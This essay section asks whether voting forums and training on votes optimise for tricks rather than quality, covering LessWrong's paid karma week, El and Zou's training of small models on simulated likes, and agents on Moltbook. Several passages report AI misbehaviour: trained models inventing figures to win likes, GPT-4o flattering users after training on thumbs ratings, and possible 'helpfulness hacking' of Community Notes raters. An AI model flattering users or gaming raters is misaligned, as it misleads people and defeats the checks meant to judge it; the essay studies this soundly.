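Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who had rated the tweets at the top of their feeds. They measured tricks by how much anger a reader saw in a tweet, and quality by the number of likes. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in the feed that Twitter chose and 0.09 in the chronological one. Non-political tweets in the chronological feed showed no clear relationship. This is weak support, because the correlations are small and because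 likes are themselves a kind of score, so the result may only mean that people like angry tweets.

On a voting forum, unlike the platform in this model, annoyed readers can downvote. On Twitter, somebody who reposts a tweet to mock it adds to its engagement. On a forum where most readers vote and the ranking rule subtracts downvotes, tricks that people resent should lower a writer's score. A forum that also ranks by comments, as Reddit's r/popular seems to have done by 2022, is closer to the model, because angry replies count as comments.

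In all the models, competition raises quality when extra quality brings a writer noticeably more attention and there is no easier way to get that attention. If there is an easier way, competition can still raise quality, but readers may not benefit.

### Good Heart Week

On 1 April 2022, LessWrong announced that every point of karma earned on new writing would be worth a dollar. *Replacing Karma with Good Heart Tokens (Worth $1!)* was partly an April Fools' joke, with a name that puns on Goodhart's law, but the team did intend to pay. The team said that karma was highly correlated with value, and predicted that more high-karma writing would bring better insights. In case that was wrong, they asked members to try hard not to let the money sway them. Votes counted only if they came from existing accounts other than the writer's. Members could earn at most 600 tokens and needed at least 25 to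 cash in, and a leaderboard at the top of the site showed the highest earners.

People began gaming the system on the first day. The team caught three accounts trading votes, one with "evil sock puppet" in its name, and fined each 1,000 tokens, about five times what the most successful writer had earned by then. After a mock legal appeal, the team let two of the accounts keep what their posts had earned, minus 50 tokens. One of these belonged to johnswentworth, who posted an essay on the cost of college the same day. Readers evidently valued the essay, which has a score of 368 in a list of the day's posts on the page of *Taking Good Heart Tokens Seriously, So Help Me God*.

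Gordon Seidoh Worley asked people to upvote a post so that the money it earned could go into a donation lottery, in which the winner decides which charity gets the pot. In *good heart donation lottery*, a notice on a related forum, he admitted he had no idea whether LessWrong had the funds. But there was some chance that it did, and voting took very little effort. A guess about what the new rule might pay was enough for him to act on it without any experience of it.

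The next day, the team announced that the payments would continue until 7 April, and banned vote trading and fundraising posts. Upvotes on a fundraiser mostly reflect support for its cause, not the quality of the writing. The team also decided to pay more for an upvote on a post than for one on a comment, at first four times as much and later three times. It expected permanent payments to harm the site by attracting writers and voters with different motives, but thought a week of payments might get people to write things they had been putting off.

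Worley then had to earn tokens with ordinary posts. He had promised at least $1,000 to the lottery whatever happened, and wanted to recover as much of it as he could. In *How I Got So Much GHT*, written when he was fourth on the leaderboard, he says he stuck to subjects he already knew well, mostly his job as a software engineer, and wrote from personal experience. He avoided controversial topics and anything that would appeal only to specialists, which ruled out AI safety and Zen. He concentrated on posts because his comments rarely did well, and spent one or two hours on each. He posted every day, linked back to his earlier posts, and sometimes posted again when something did badly.

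His posts typically got 10 to 20 upvotes, so at three or four dollars each he could expect $30 to $80 per post. He didn't consider this an abuse of the system, because he was giving people what they wanted to read. He also thought that readers had noticed his posts partly because the lottery had made his name familiar, so he continued to benefit from the fundraiser after the ban.

His account is clear evidence of strategic writing. Before anyone had voted on the posts, he picked their topics and formats for the tokens they would bring. He then concluded from the votes that he had been too careful in the past and should publish quickly written posts more often, which is closer to reinforcement.

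Readers disagreed about the results. One felt overwhelmed by the amount of brilliant writing, while another thought the payments had encouraged a lot of bad posts. Several people published drafts that had been sitting around for months. The tokens cannot have influenced what those drafts originally said, but they did influence which ones other people got to read. One writer had felt tempted to publish drafts before they were ready, but said the extension to a week made it worth improving them first.

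Voters changed their behaviour too. On the first day, they tolerated posts that more or less begged for money, but according to one reader they soon started downvoting such posts heavily. Others became reluctant to downvote because it felt like taking money from someone. Some people commented less because they didn't want to look greedy. One member objected to the team's plan to check votes for signs of cheating, and stayed away for the rest of the week.

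These reactions don't show whether the writing got better or worse on average. The people who tried hardest to earn tokens had chosen to do so, and Worley thought he would have done much less well if more of the site's best-known authors had joined in. Some members ignored the payments because they took them for a joke. There was also no comparable group of unpaid writers, and a dollar per vote is a much stronger incentive than ordinary karma. The week did show that some people change what they write as soon as the reward changes, but it was too short to test the team's main worry, that payments would gradually change who came to the site.

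### LessWrong's karma target

The people who run a forum can also pursue its scores. In the third quarter of 2019, the LessWrong team tried to increase the total karma that the site generated. It chose projects by how much karma they were likely to produce in the long run, and left out ideas that would obviously have raised the number without improving the site. The team stopped logging members out automatically, let them subscribe to authors, added a section for short posts and encouraged particular people to write. One team member said that, without the target, they would probably have spent less time talking to authors and more on a tool for working on open research questions.

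Karma rose by 40 per cent from the previous quarter, after a rise of 20 per cent the quarter before. The team had hoped for 7 per cent growth a week, a rate investors expect of a successful start-up, but achieved about 2 per cent. The team took this as good evidence that rapid growth would not be easy.

A reader who had worked at start-ups doubted that the team had learned much. He thought the rise looked like normal variation, and that the team had probably been planning most of the projects anyway. He recommended showing small changes to a random half of users and comparing the two halves. The team replied that this doesn't work well for social features, which are of little use if only half of the members have them. It said it could also identify some of the gains directly, by adding up the karma of posts whose authors would probably not have written them without encouragement. But it agreed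 to try randomised tests, and both sides thought that pushing hard on one simple number would be a mistake for a site like LessWrong.

The team considers karma a better proxy than page views, and it trusts its annual review, in which members vote again on older posts, more than karma. As of April 2022, the most-viewed post of the year had failed every review, and one of the twenty most-viewed posts in the site's history was a bad joke about having an orange for a head.

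## Training: AI systems that learn from votes or write for them

A vote can change how Ana writes only if she sees it and reacts to it. When the writer is a language model, software can use the votes to adjust the model's *parameters*, the internal numbers that determine what it writes, even if the votes never appear in the model's input.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters. They trained separate versions to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. The social media task is the closest to writing for a forum.

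### From likes to parameters

For social media posts, the training had four steps:

1. The model reads a news article and an instruction to write the post that will get the most likes while staying faithful to the facts. It writes out some reasoning and then a post. It does this twice, so there are two different posts about each article.
2. Twenty simulated readers each choose which of the two posts to like. Every reader is GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, playing a character from a short biography. One sample biography is of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
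3. Software keeps the post that most of the readers preferred, together with the reasoning that led to it, and discards the other.
4. *Fine-tuning*, which means further training of an existing model, makes the text that was kept more probable as a response to that article. Strictly speaking, it leaves the original parameters alone and adjusts a much smaller set added alongside them.

El and Zou used 1,024 articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. They trained the model with a method called rejection fine-tuning. They then tried a version they call text feedback, which also trains the model to predict what each of the twenty readers thought of the two posts.

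A model trained this way changes gradually, like the toy program that came to open its posts with questions. If half of its posts open with a question, and those posts beat ones that open with a statement 70 per cent of the time, 60 per cent of the winning posts will open with a question. El and Zou trained on a single round of winners.

They then had simulated readers choose between posts by the trained and untrained versions of each model. They also had GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, check every post for two faults. A post counted as disinformation if it contained a number or other quantitative claim that was not in the article, and as unsafe encouragement if it promoted dangerous or illegal acts.

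| | Wins against untrained version | Posts with added numbers | Posts with unsafe encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 1.66% | 1.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 3.97% | 1.69% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 4.79% | 1.86% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 7.78% | 0.98% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 6.64% | 1.24% |
| Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 5.53% | 1.37% |

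The paper's abstract reports 188.6 per cent more disinformation. That figure is Qwen's increase, from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's rate fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent, or from about 80 posts to 57. Even after training, Qwen added numbers less often than Llama did. Averaged over both models and both methods, the relative increase is 71 per cent, but the rate rose by only half a percentage point. The relative increase is large because Qwen started from a low rate.

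Favouring posts with added numbers can't easily account for all of Qwen's rise. Each article had two posts and one winner, so even if posts with an added number always won, their share of the winners could be at most about double their original share, or 3.3 per cent. Qwen exceeded that under both methods. Perhaps it learned something more general, such as using more figures of every kind, which gives it more chances to get one wrong. One article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan. The untrained model's post gave no death toll, the post from rejection fine-tuning gave 78, and the post from text feedback gave 80.

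Chance may also have affected the results. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city or the country. The untrained models were the same as before and their instructions did not describe the readers, yet Qwen now started at 2.70 per cent and Llama at 5.86, so the rates can evidently differ by a point or two without any training. With these readers, Qwen's rate fell to 2.38 per cent after rejection fine-tuning and rose to 4.79 after text feedback, while Llama's fell slightly with either method.

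The results for elections are more consistent. Charged populist phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken", as detected by GPT-4o, became more common in both models' output, with both training methods and both sets of readers. With the first set of readers, Qwen's rate rose from 26.7 to about 30 per cent and Llama's from 23.0 to about 25 per cent.

### What simulated voters can show

El and Zou compared each model with itself, which avoids the differences in skill between writers that complicate the studies of human forums. Any difference too large to be chance was therefore caused by the training, but not necessarily by the readers' choices. Fine-tuning a model on its own posts could change its writing even if the winners were picked at random, and El and Zou did not train a version on randomly picked winners for comparison.

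The simulated readers saw only the two posts and could not check them against the article, so a post would rarely lose a like over a wrong death toll. El and Zou acknowledge that real people may know more about the subject and penalise made-up details. The simulated readers also had to like one of the posts, whereas forum members can ignore both or downvote them. They didn't see one another's votes, and no ranking rule gave early favourites a larger audience. All twenty were the same model playing different parts, so they may share tastes that people lack, including a liking for text that resembles their own.

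El and Zou tested one result on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the untrained Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained version's description in 56.2 per cent of 925 choices, close to the 55.9 per cent among simulated shoppers. The result is less certain than the paper's significance test suggests, because the test treated the choices as independent even though each person made about 25. It is still reasonable evidence that training a model on simulated approval can make people prefer its writing. But El and Zou didn't ask people to judge the social media posts, so we don't know whether human readers would have rewarded the added numbers.

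### Thumbs up and thumbs down

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that it had trained partly with a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it believed that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

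Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on the signal from users' thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the thumbs make up 30 per cent of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 7.1 to 6.2. At 50 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5. The two tie at about 43 per cent, so a modest increase in the weight of the thumbs can reverse which answer training favours, even if neither signal's scores change.

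OpenAI made this diagnosis after the event and didn't say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said it missed the problem because it gave more weight to successful trials with a small number of users than to expert testers who felt the model was slightly off. A trial that measures whether users like a model won't reveal flattery as a fault if they enjoy being flattered.

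Meta has used a similar signal, the "Love" reaction that users of its Meta AI chatbot can give an answer by pressing and holding it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how a team used a million answers, some with this reaction and some without, to train a *reward model*, a program that predicts how people will rate a piece of text. Training could then reward new answers for their predicted chance of a Love, alongside other reward models based on annotators' judgements. The Love model was biased towards unsafe answers, and filtering the examples behind this bias out of its training data barely helped.

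In both cases, the person who rates the answer is also the person it addresses. Ana can't compliment each reader of her guide individually, but a chatbot can agree with every user, including two who disagree with each other. Training on these ratings may therefore reward flattery more than training on forum votes would.

### Rewarding agreement across viewpoints

On X, members of the Community Notes programme write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other members rate the notes. X shows a note widely only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting language models write notes too and training them on the ratings, while leaving the rating to people.

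The ranking rule predicts each rating as a sum:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is how generous this particular rater is. The last term is the match between the rater's viewpoint, f_u, and the note's slant, f_n. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint, and this is its helpfulness score. The software estimates all of these numbers from the ratings, attributing as much of the variation as possible to viewpoint.

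Suppose 90 raters belong to one camp, with a viewpoint of +1, and 10 belong to the other, with a viewpoint of −1. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. For simplicity, μ is 0.5 and every i_u is 0.

| | Larger camp | Smaller camp | Helpful minus not helpful | Helpfulness score (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 90 of 90 find it helpful | 0 of 10 | 80 | 0 |
| Note with broad appeal | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 60 | 0.3 |

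On a forum that subtracts downvotes from upvotes, the partisan note would rank first. Under the Community Notes rule, a slant of 0.5 fully explains the note's ratings, so its score is zero. A writer in the larger camp therefore gains nothing by pleasing that camp more, and scores higher by removing what the smaller camp objects to.

Li and colleagues suggest training a model for this with a reward model that predicts how various types of raters would respond to a draft. The formula would turn these predictions into an expected helpfulness score, and training would make the model more likely to write high-scoring drafts. Nobody would have to read most of the drafts. But if the predictions were systematically wrong, training would favour the drafts that benefited from the error.

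Under this rule, a note can also get a high score even if it repeats a falsehood that both camps believe. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model produces polished, well-sourced notes that convince raters without being accurate. They expect this danger to grow as models get better at assembling evidence for almost any claim. They also fear that maximising the score would lead to a single bland, inoffensive style, and suggest also rewarding novelty as a partial remedy. If the model also chose which posts to write about, training could push it towards easier subjects, because even an accurate note may score close to zero where the two camps agree on almost nothing.

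*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers on X have supported an 86 per cent growth in the number of notes that raters found helpful and X showed broadly. The community influences one of these writers, the Community Writer, partly through model training. Two other models, a Notable Post Model and a Deletion Model, focus raters' time on the notes most likely to succeed, but this filtering doesn't change how the writer writes. Most of the successful AI notes were on posts for which nobody else had proposed a note, so much of the growth probably comes from covering more posts. The 86 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that training on ratings improves the writing.

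In a field test on X, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared notes by a language model with notes by people. Raters found 18 per cent of the human notes helpful enough to show, against 13 per cent of the model's, but they also rejected 4.1 per cent of the human notes as unhelpful, against 1.1 per cent of the model's. Both rates may be lower for the model because it writes in the inoffensive style that Li and colleagues describe, or because it submitted its notes later than people did. The later notes collected fewer ratings, and the ranking rule holds back notes with few ratings.

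Li and colleagues called their proposal reinforcement learning from community feedback. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training on preferences inferred from scientific citations, so results under that name don't always concern votes or agreement across viewpoints.

### Moltbook, where scores do not retrain the writers

Moltbook is a Reddit-style site that launched in January 2026. AI agents write the posts and comments and cast the votes. People can watch but not take part directly, though they own the agents and can tell them what to do. Each agent is a language model connected to software, usually a program called OpenClaw, that starts it up at intervals and lets it act online.

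Votes on Moltbook do not normally change the model's parameters. They can influence an agent's writing only through its *context*, the text the model reads before it writes, such as its instructions, its notes from earlier sessions and the page it has just opened.

Suppose an agent writes a long repair guide for Ana's forum, and the guide scores 40. If engineers use that score in training, the model will become slightly more likely to write long guides, even where nobody mentions scores. If the agent only reads the score in its notes, it may write another long guide, but deleting the score from the notes would remove the influence. An experimenter could tell these effects apart by hiding the scores and checking whether the writing changed. The large studies of Moltbook could not do this because they observed other people's agents.

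Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for the site's first month and compared their behaviour before and after their most-upvoted post. They concluded from two findings that agents respond strongly to social rewards. First, agents with the most karma wrote about 60 per cent of their posts after their most-upvoted one, compared with about 35 per cent for agents with a karma of around 5. Second, agents' posts after that point were less similar in meaning to their *personas*, the descriptions of themselves on their profiles. The average similarity score fell from 0.345 to 0.256 across 9,214 agents, and 71 per cent of them had a lower score than before.

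The first result could arise without any response to votes. If an agent makes *n* posts and each is equally likely to be the most popular, then on average a share of (*n* − 1) ÷ 2*n* of its posts will come after the most popular one. That is 33 per cent for an agent with three posts and 45 per cent for one with ten. Agents with little karma tend to have posted little, so 35 per cent is about what chance would produce. The 60 per cent is higher than chance, but posts on Moltbook soon faced much more competition. In early February, the share that received any comment fell from 90 to 32 per cent as the number of posts grew rapidly. An agent's most popular post was therefore likely to be an early one, followed by many others.

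The fall in similarity needs a comparison group, such as agents of the same age with no popular post, because similarity also declined over the first week among agents in general. Standardised commands for trading a token made up 57 per cent of posts in the data, and most appeared on a single day, 9 February. An agent that posted these commands would suddenly have looked very unlike its persona, however many upvotes it had received. Personas and posts didn't match closely to begin with. When Feng and colleagues paired personas with random agents' posts and comments, the median similarity was 0.49.

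### The opposite finding

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) concluded that Moltbook's agents ignore feedback. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of, for example, ten. They then measured whether each group moved closer in meaning to the highest-scoring 30 per cent of the previous group's posts and further from the lowest-scoring 30 per cent. If the distance to the highest-scoring posts fell by 0.02 and the distance to the lowest-scoring ones rose by 0.03, the agent's "net progress" would be 0.05.

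They then randomly shuffled the scores within each group and repeated the calculation. If agents had been learning from votes, the real scores should have produced more progress than the shuffled ones. The two sets of results were almost identical and centred on zero, both for meaning and for the wording of short phrases.

Shuffling is a better test of learning from votes than Feng and colleagues' comparison, because it removes only the link with scores and keeps every other change in an agent's writing. The two findings are compatible, since an agent can drift away from its persona without moving towards what readers upvoted. Together, they suggest that something other than votes caused the drift.

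The test may still have missed some learning, because Moltbook's votes contain little information. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments and found that 53.9 per cent of the posts and 97.3 per cent of the comments had no upvotes. Downvotes were almost non-existent, and post length explained only about 0.4 per cent of the variance in upvotes. If half the posts in a group of ten are tied at zero, choosing the "worst" three is largely arbitrary. An agent that studied its scores would have the same difficulty.

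Humans and the agents may differ little in how much they learn from votes, although Li, Li and Zhou present the agents' inertia as a sharp contrast with human communities. Lambert and colleagues found that human Reddit users also hardly changed the text of their later posts after one scored highly.

Studies also disagree about what karma on Moltbook means. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between an agent's karma and its number of followers, and interpreted this as a sign that agents trust those with a good record. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.001. A few extreme accounts could produce this difference, since the agent with the most karma had 235,000 points from four posts. The topics of posts are also weak evidence that agents want karma. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*,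 gave one group of early posts a label that mentions seeking karma, but a language model can write about wanting karma even if its score has never affected what it writes.

### Instructions and memory

Agents on Moltbook did change their behaviour when their instructions changed. By default, an OpenClaw agent downloads a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and works through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered old versions of the site's instruction files from an internet archive and compared the agents' behaviour before and after each change. When the site limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions that day fell from 33 to 4. Around 1 March, the site introduced a new checklist with an instruction not to post just because it had been a while, and the number of posts per day roughly halved.

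The evidence about upvoting is weaker. An earlier file had recommended upvoting, but only the March version made it a step in the checklist. The share of comments with an upvote then rose from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent, which the team attributes to the new instruction. The instruction also covered posts, but the share of posts with an upvote fell slightly over the same few days.

For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), Wilson, Dang and colleagues ran thirteen of their own Moltbook agents for a week, which gave them more control. They gave four agents the same model and different personality files. One averaged 9 words per post or comment and another 261. When they kept the files the same and varied the model, the averages ranged only from 92 to 216. Changing a page of text can therefore affect the length of an agent's posts and comments at least as much as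 changing its model.

Text can also preserve the effects of feedback, but studies differ on how much Moltbook's agents remember. Zerhoudi and colleagues say the agents have no lasting memory between sessions. The agents that Wilson and colleagues ran in the spring had a memory file and one continuous session, in which the software summarised older material once the context was full. Such an agent could remember what scores well from one day to the next, provided the summary included it. Some owners also let their agents rewrite their own personality files, so a week's votes could create a lasting habit without changing the model's parameters. Wilson and colleagues did not allow this, because other agents' personalities had drifted when they could edit their files.

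## Optimiser: whether a ranking system is one, and how far it resembles training

People who complain that a forum optimises for outrage may be blaming the sorting formula alone. They may instead be blaming the formula and its voters, since the formula has little to sort by without votes, or the whole community, including the writers, who learn, plan, join and quit.

The answer also depends on how "optimiser" is defined. Roughly, an optimiser is a process that reliably moves things towards the top of some ordering, but researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition. *Defining optimization*, a research group's outline of its work, lists finding one among the group's core problems. Three existing proposals lead to different conclusions about whether a forum is an optimiser.

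### Hitting a small target

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, measures optimisation by how unlikely such a good result would be by chance. He ranks all possible outcomes by the preferences attributed to the process, then finds the share that are at least as good as the actual one. The base-2 logarithm of that share's reciprocal gives the optimisation in bits. A one-in-a-million result represents about 20 bits.

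By this count, even the sorting formula scores highly. Ten posts can appear in 3,628,800 orders, and only one matches the formula exactly, which makes 21.8 bits. But a program that sorted the posts alphabetically would score the same. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky adds a condition that excludes such cases. If a coin always lands heads, we can just say so, and we gain nothing by attributing a goal to it. Describing something as an optimiser helps when we can predict the result but not the steps, as when a chess player expects to lose to a strong program without knowing which moves it will make. The sorting formula doesn't meet this condition, because anyone who has the votes and times can work out every step.

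With voters, the steps become hard to predict. Somebody might correctly predict that the top posts on Ana's cycling forum next Tuesday will be combative, without knowing which posts they will be. Suppose half of all posts are combative, and so are all ten at the top of the page. Ten posts picked at random would all be combative one time in 1,024, so the page shows 10 bits of optimisation towards combativeness. If only seven of the top ten were combative, the page would show 2.5 bits, because a random ten would include at least seven combative posts about one time in six.

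These figures depend on a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default distribution, which is what we would expect if nobody acted. Suppose that half of the posts would be combative without votes, but 70 per cent now are because writers have responded to votes. Ten random posts from the present forum would all be combative 2.8 per cent of the time, so sorting and voting account for 5.1 of the 10 bits. The other 4.9 come from the change in what people write, and are attributable to the community as a whole.

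They also depend on choosing a target that we can measure without looking at votes, and on naming it in advance. High scores won't do, because the formula puts high-scoring posts at the top by design. One reader of *Optimization* objected that we could explain any behaviour as the optimisation of some preference. Yudkowsky answered that we can infer the preference from part of the evidence and use it to predict the rest. For Ana's forum, that could mean studying the front pages for January, deciding that the target is combativeness, and having moderators clear the page on 1 February. If the new pages keep returning to the same narrow range of combativeness, the formula and its voters count as an optimiser for combative posts.

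Some forums would fail this test because the kind of post they favour changes in a cycle. If long guides push out jokes, jokes push out news and news pushes out long guides, Yudkowsky would not call this optimisation. A commenter replied that a prisoner offered food, water or a book every few hours doesn't choose the same thing each time. Similarly, readers who have had enough long guides may want variety, and then the target would be a varied page.

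A high number of bits does not mean that an optimiser is intelligent. The best of 1,000 posts is a one-in-a-thousand result, or about 10 bits of optimisation, but it took 1,000 posts to get it. Yudkowsky suggests measuring intelligence by dividing the optimisation achieved by the resources used, and considers evolution stupid by that standard.

### Returning after a disturbance

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, looks instead at how a system responds to interference. An optimising system tends to move from a wide range of starting points, its *basin of attraction*, to a much smaller *target set*, even if something disturbs it on the way. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving an estimate. If somebody overwrites the estimate halfway through, the program continues from the new number and reaches the same answer. Rolling billiard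 balls aren't an optimising system, because moving one changes where they come to rest. A bottle cap isn't one either, because it keeps water in but doesn't bring spilled water back.

If somebody shuffles Ana's front page, the formula restores the order at the next refresh. The software is therefore an optimising system, but a very weak one, like a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley. It corrects only the order of the posts, so if somebody tampers with the votes, it sorts by the altered votes.

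The experiments with random votes tested whether other users would correct those votes. On the unnamed news site, users made up for the random downvotes but not the upvotes. On Reddit, posts didn't fully recover from either. Voters therefore don't reliably return a post to the score it would have had without the random votes.

The target might still be a kind of page. Flint points out that a tree with a branch cut off ends up a different shape but still grows to full size. Likewise, a random vote might change which post leads the page, but the leading post might be combative either way. The experiments recorded scores, so they can't show whether this happens.

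For the whole community, the target would be some mix of writing, and the test would be to change the mix and see whether it returns to the target. Suppose combative writers triple their output relative to mild ones every six months. A forum where 10 per cent of posts are combative would reach 90 per cent in two years. If moderators then banned enough combative writers to cut the share to 50 per cent, it would be back at 90 per cent a year later. This forum is an optimising system under Flint's definition, and its basin includes every starting mix with any combative writers.

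Now suppose that members upvote whichever kind of post is already in the majority. A forum that starts at 60 per cent combative drifts towards 100, while one that starts at 40 drifts towards zero. A large enough ban would permanently turn a combative forum into a mild one. Somebody who visited when 90 per cent of posts were combative could not tell this kind of forum from the previous one without disturbing it.

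Political polarisation on Reddit offers a rough natural test of whether a ranking system returns to a target after a disturbance. Waller and Anderson's measure of polarisation stayed within a fairly narrow range for four years, jumped around the 2016 election, and had not returned to that range two years later. This is some evidence that the earlier level was not a target, unless the election permanently changed conditions and the disturbance therefore never ended.

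Flint also asks how easily a small change could give a system a new target. Flipping one sign in a robot's code might make it carry a ball uphill instead of down, but no change that small would redirect a ball rolling on its own. A forum is like the robot in that a programmer could reverse its display order by changing one character, but its writers might not start writing to suit the new order.

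Flint thinks the question of which part of a system is doing the optimising often has no answer. Somebody trying to get rich needs a working liver, but it would be odd to call the liver an optimiser for money. A forum whose writers are also its voters, like a tree, doesn't divide into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. We can still remove the ranking formula, for example by showing posts in random order, and see whether the community returns to the same mix.

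### Selection and control

Demski (2019) argues in *Selection vs Control* that people use "optimisation" for two different things. A *selection* process can try many options, gets feedback on each, and needs only one good result at the end. A *control* process has one chance. For example, a heat-seeking missile can't fly ten routes and keep the best, so it must use its sensors to correct its course on the way.

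The sorting formula is the simplest kind of selection, a filter that compares posts that already exist. With voters included, the selection repeats every day, but it no longer fits Demski's description perfectly, because the forum has to show a post to people to find out whether it is good, and a bad post wastes their time. Demski discusses a similar problem, the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler learns which slot machine pays best by playing them all with real money, and counts it as control because every play matters.

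The community has only one history, so nobody can rerun last year under a different formula. This year's front page also affects who will be around to write next year's. That makes the problem one of control, though it doesn't mean that anyone or anything is directing the community.

A system made up of only votes and a formula has nothing that compares the state of the forum with a desired state. If everyone who writes long guides leaves Ana's forum, the formula will promote the best of whatever remains. A controller designed to maintain the supply of long guides would respond, for example by inviting new writers. LessWrong's team acted as a controller when it set itself a karma target and encouraged particular people to write.

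Demski is not certain that the distinction sorts things into two groups, and suggests that it may instead describe two ways of analysing the same thing. Applied to the three candidates, the accounts give these results:

| | Sorting formula | Formula and voters | Whole community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No, since "it sorts" predicts just as much | Yes, if a target named in advance predicts new pages | The same, with a baseline of what people would write without votes |
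| Flint | Yes, but very weakly | Not for the scores of single posts; unknown for kinds of post | Only if the mix of writing returns after a disturbance |
| Demski | Selection, in one step | Repeated selection, with costly trials | A control problem, often without a controller |

The term "optimiser" is easiest to justify for the formula and its voters, which together select posts. To call the whole community an optimiser is to predict how it would respond to interference, and evidence that it now contains a lot of outrage is not enough to support that prediction.

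### The forum and a training run

Training is also repeated selection, at least in the version that El and Zou used to teach small language models to win likes from simulated readers. The two processes have corresponding parts:

| | El and Zou's training | A voting forum |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Posts by one model | Posts by many people, and the people themselves |
| What gets a score | Two posts about the same article, from the same twenty readers | Any post, from whoever happens to see it |
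| What changes | The model's parameters | The order of the page, who takes part, and what writers choose to do |
| How credit reaches its source | Software calculates how each parameter affects the winning text | The writer guesses |
| How successes last | In the changed parameters | In archives, habits and imitation, and in the writers who stay |
| Whether the measure stays fixed | Yes, during the run | No, because voters, tastes and rules all change |

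A ranking system resembles training most closely in its repeated scoring. Imagine a forum where half the writers always open with a question and half never do, and each group's output grows in proportion to its average score. If questions score twice as well as statements, they spread exactly as they did in the toy program that learned to open its posts with questions, and reach 89 per cent of posts after three rounds. Both processes also share the weakness that they produce more questions even if questions score well for some reason other than quality. If the votes stopped and everyone wrote one more post, the program would still open 89 per cent of its posts with a question, but only half the forum's members would, because their habits never changed.

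Assigning credit means working out which choices readers liked and then making similar writing more likely, and training has an advantage only in the second step. From a score alone, Ana can't tell which of her choices readers liked. Five choices with two options each give 32 combinations, so at one guide a week she would need more than seven months to try each once. El and Zou's software had the same problem. When it kept a winning post, it made the whole text more probable, including any parts that had reduced the post's likes. Only many comparisons can average such errors out. But once a text has been selected, the software can calculate how to change every parameter to make that text more likely. Nobody can calculate such changes for Ana, so she has to work out for herself how to write another guide like her successful one.

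Writers may also respond to votes in the wrong direction. Commenters on news sites and Reddit posted more after downvotes, whereas training that made low-scoring outputs more common would be faulty.

Writers also have their own reasons for writing. Ana may post long guides because she wants people to fix their gear hubs, and keep posting them however they score. A language model also has habits before this kind of training starts, but it can't keep them by leaving, whereas people who asked questions on Stack Overflow left after downvotes. Writers can also read the rules and change their behaviour before anyone has voted, as Gordon Seidoh Worley did when LessWrong paid for karma. El and Zou's models were also told to win likes, but the software would have adjusted the models even without those instructions.

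Finally, writers help set the measure they are ranked by, because they vote on one another's posts, and on LessWrong successful writers' votes count for more. In El and Zou's experiment, the models that wrote the posts had no control over how the simulated readers judged them.

### Gwern's nested levels

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern makes a broader argument for treating the two processes alike. The essay describes many systems as one optimisation process inside another. A fast inner process learns from detailed feedback that may be misleading. A slow outer process responds only to the outcomes that ultimately matter, such as bankruptcy for a company or reproduction for an animal, and removes systems whose inner process has gone too far wrong. Pain, for instance, teaches an animal within seconds, while natural selection works over many generations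 to remove animals whose sense of pain doesn't help them survive and reproduce.

On Ana's forum, voting would be the inner process, and people's decisions to keep visiting or leave would be the outer one. If catchy headlines raise scores but gradually bore readers, scores could keep rising for months before the forum emptied.

*Internet Community Design* applies the idea to online communities in more detail. On the message board 4chan, comments compete within a thread, threads compete within a board, and the most successful material spreads from the board to the rest of the internet. Threads disappear within days, but fans save copies of a joke and post new variants, so it can develop over many threads. Gwern thinks communities do best when they can move good material from fast discussion into something slower and more lasting, as some subreddits do with wikis.

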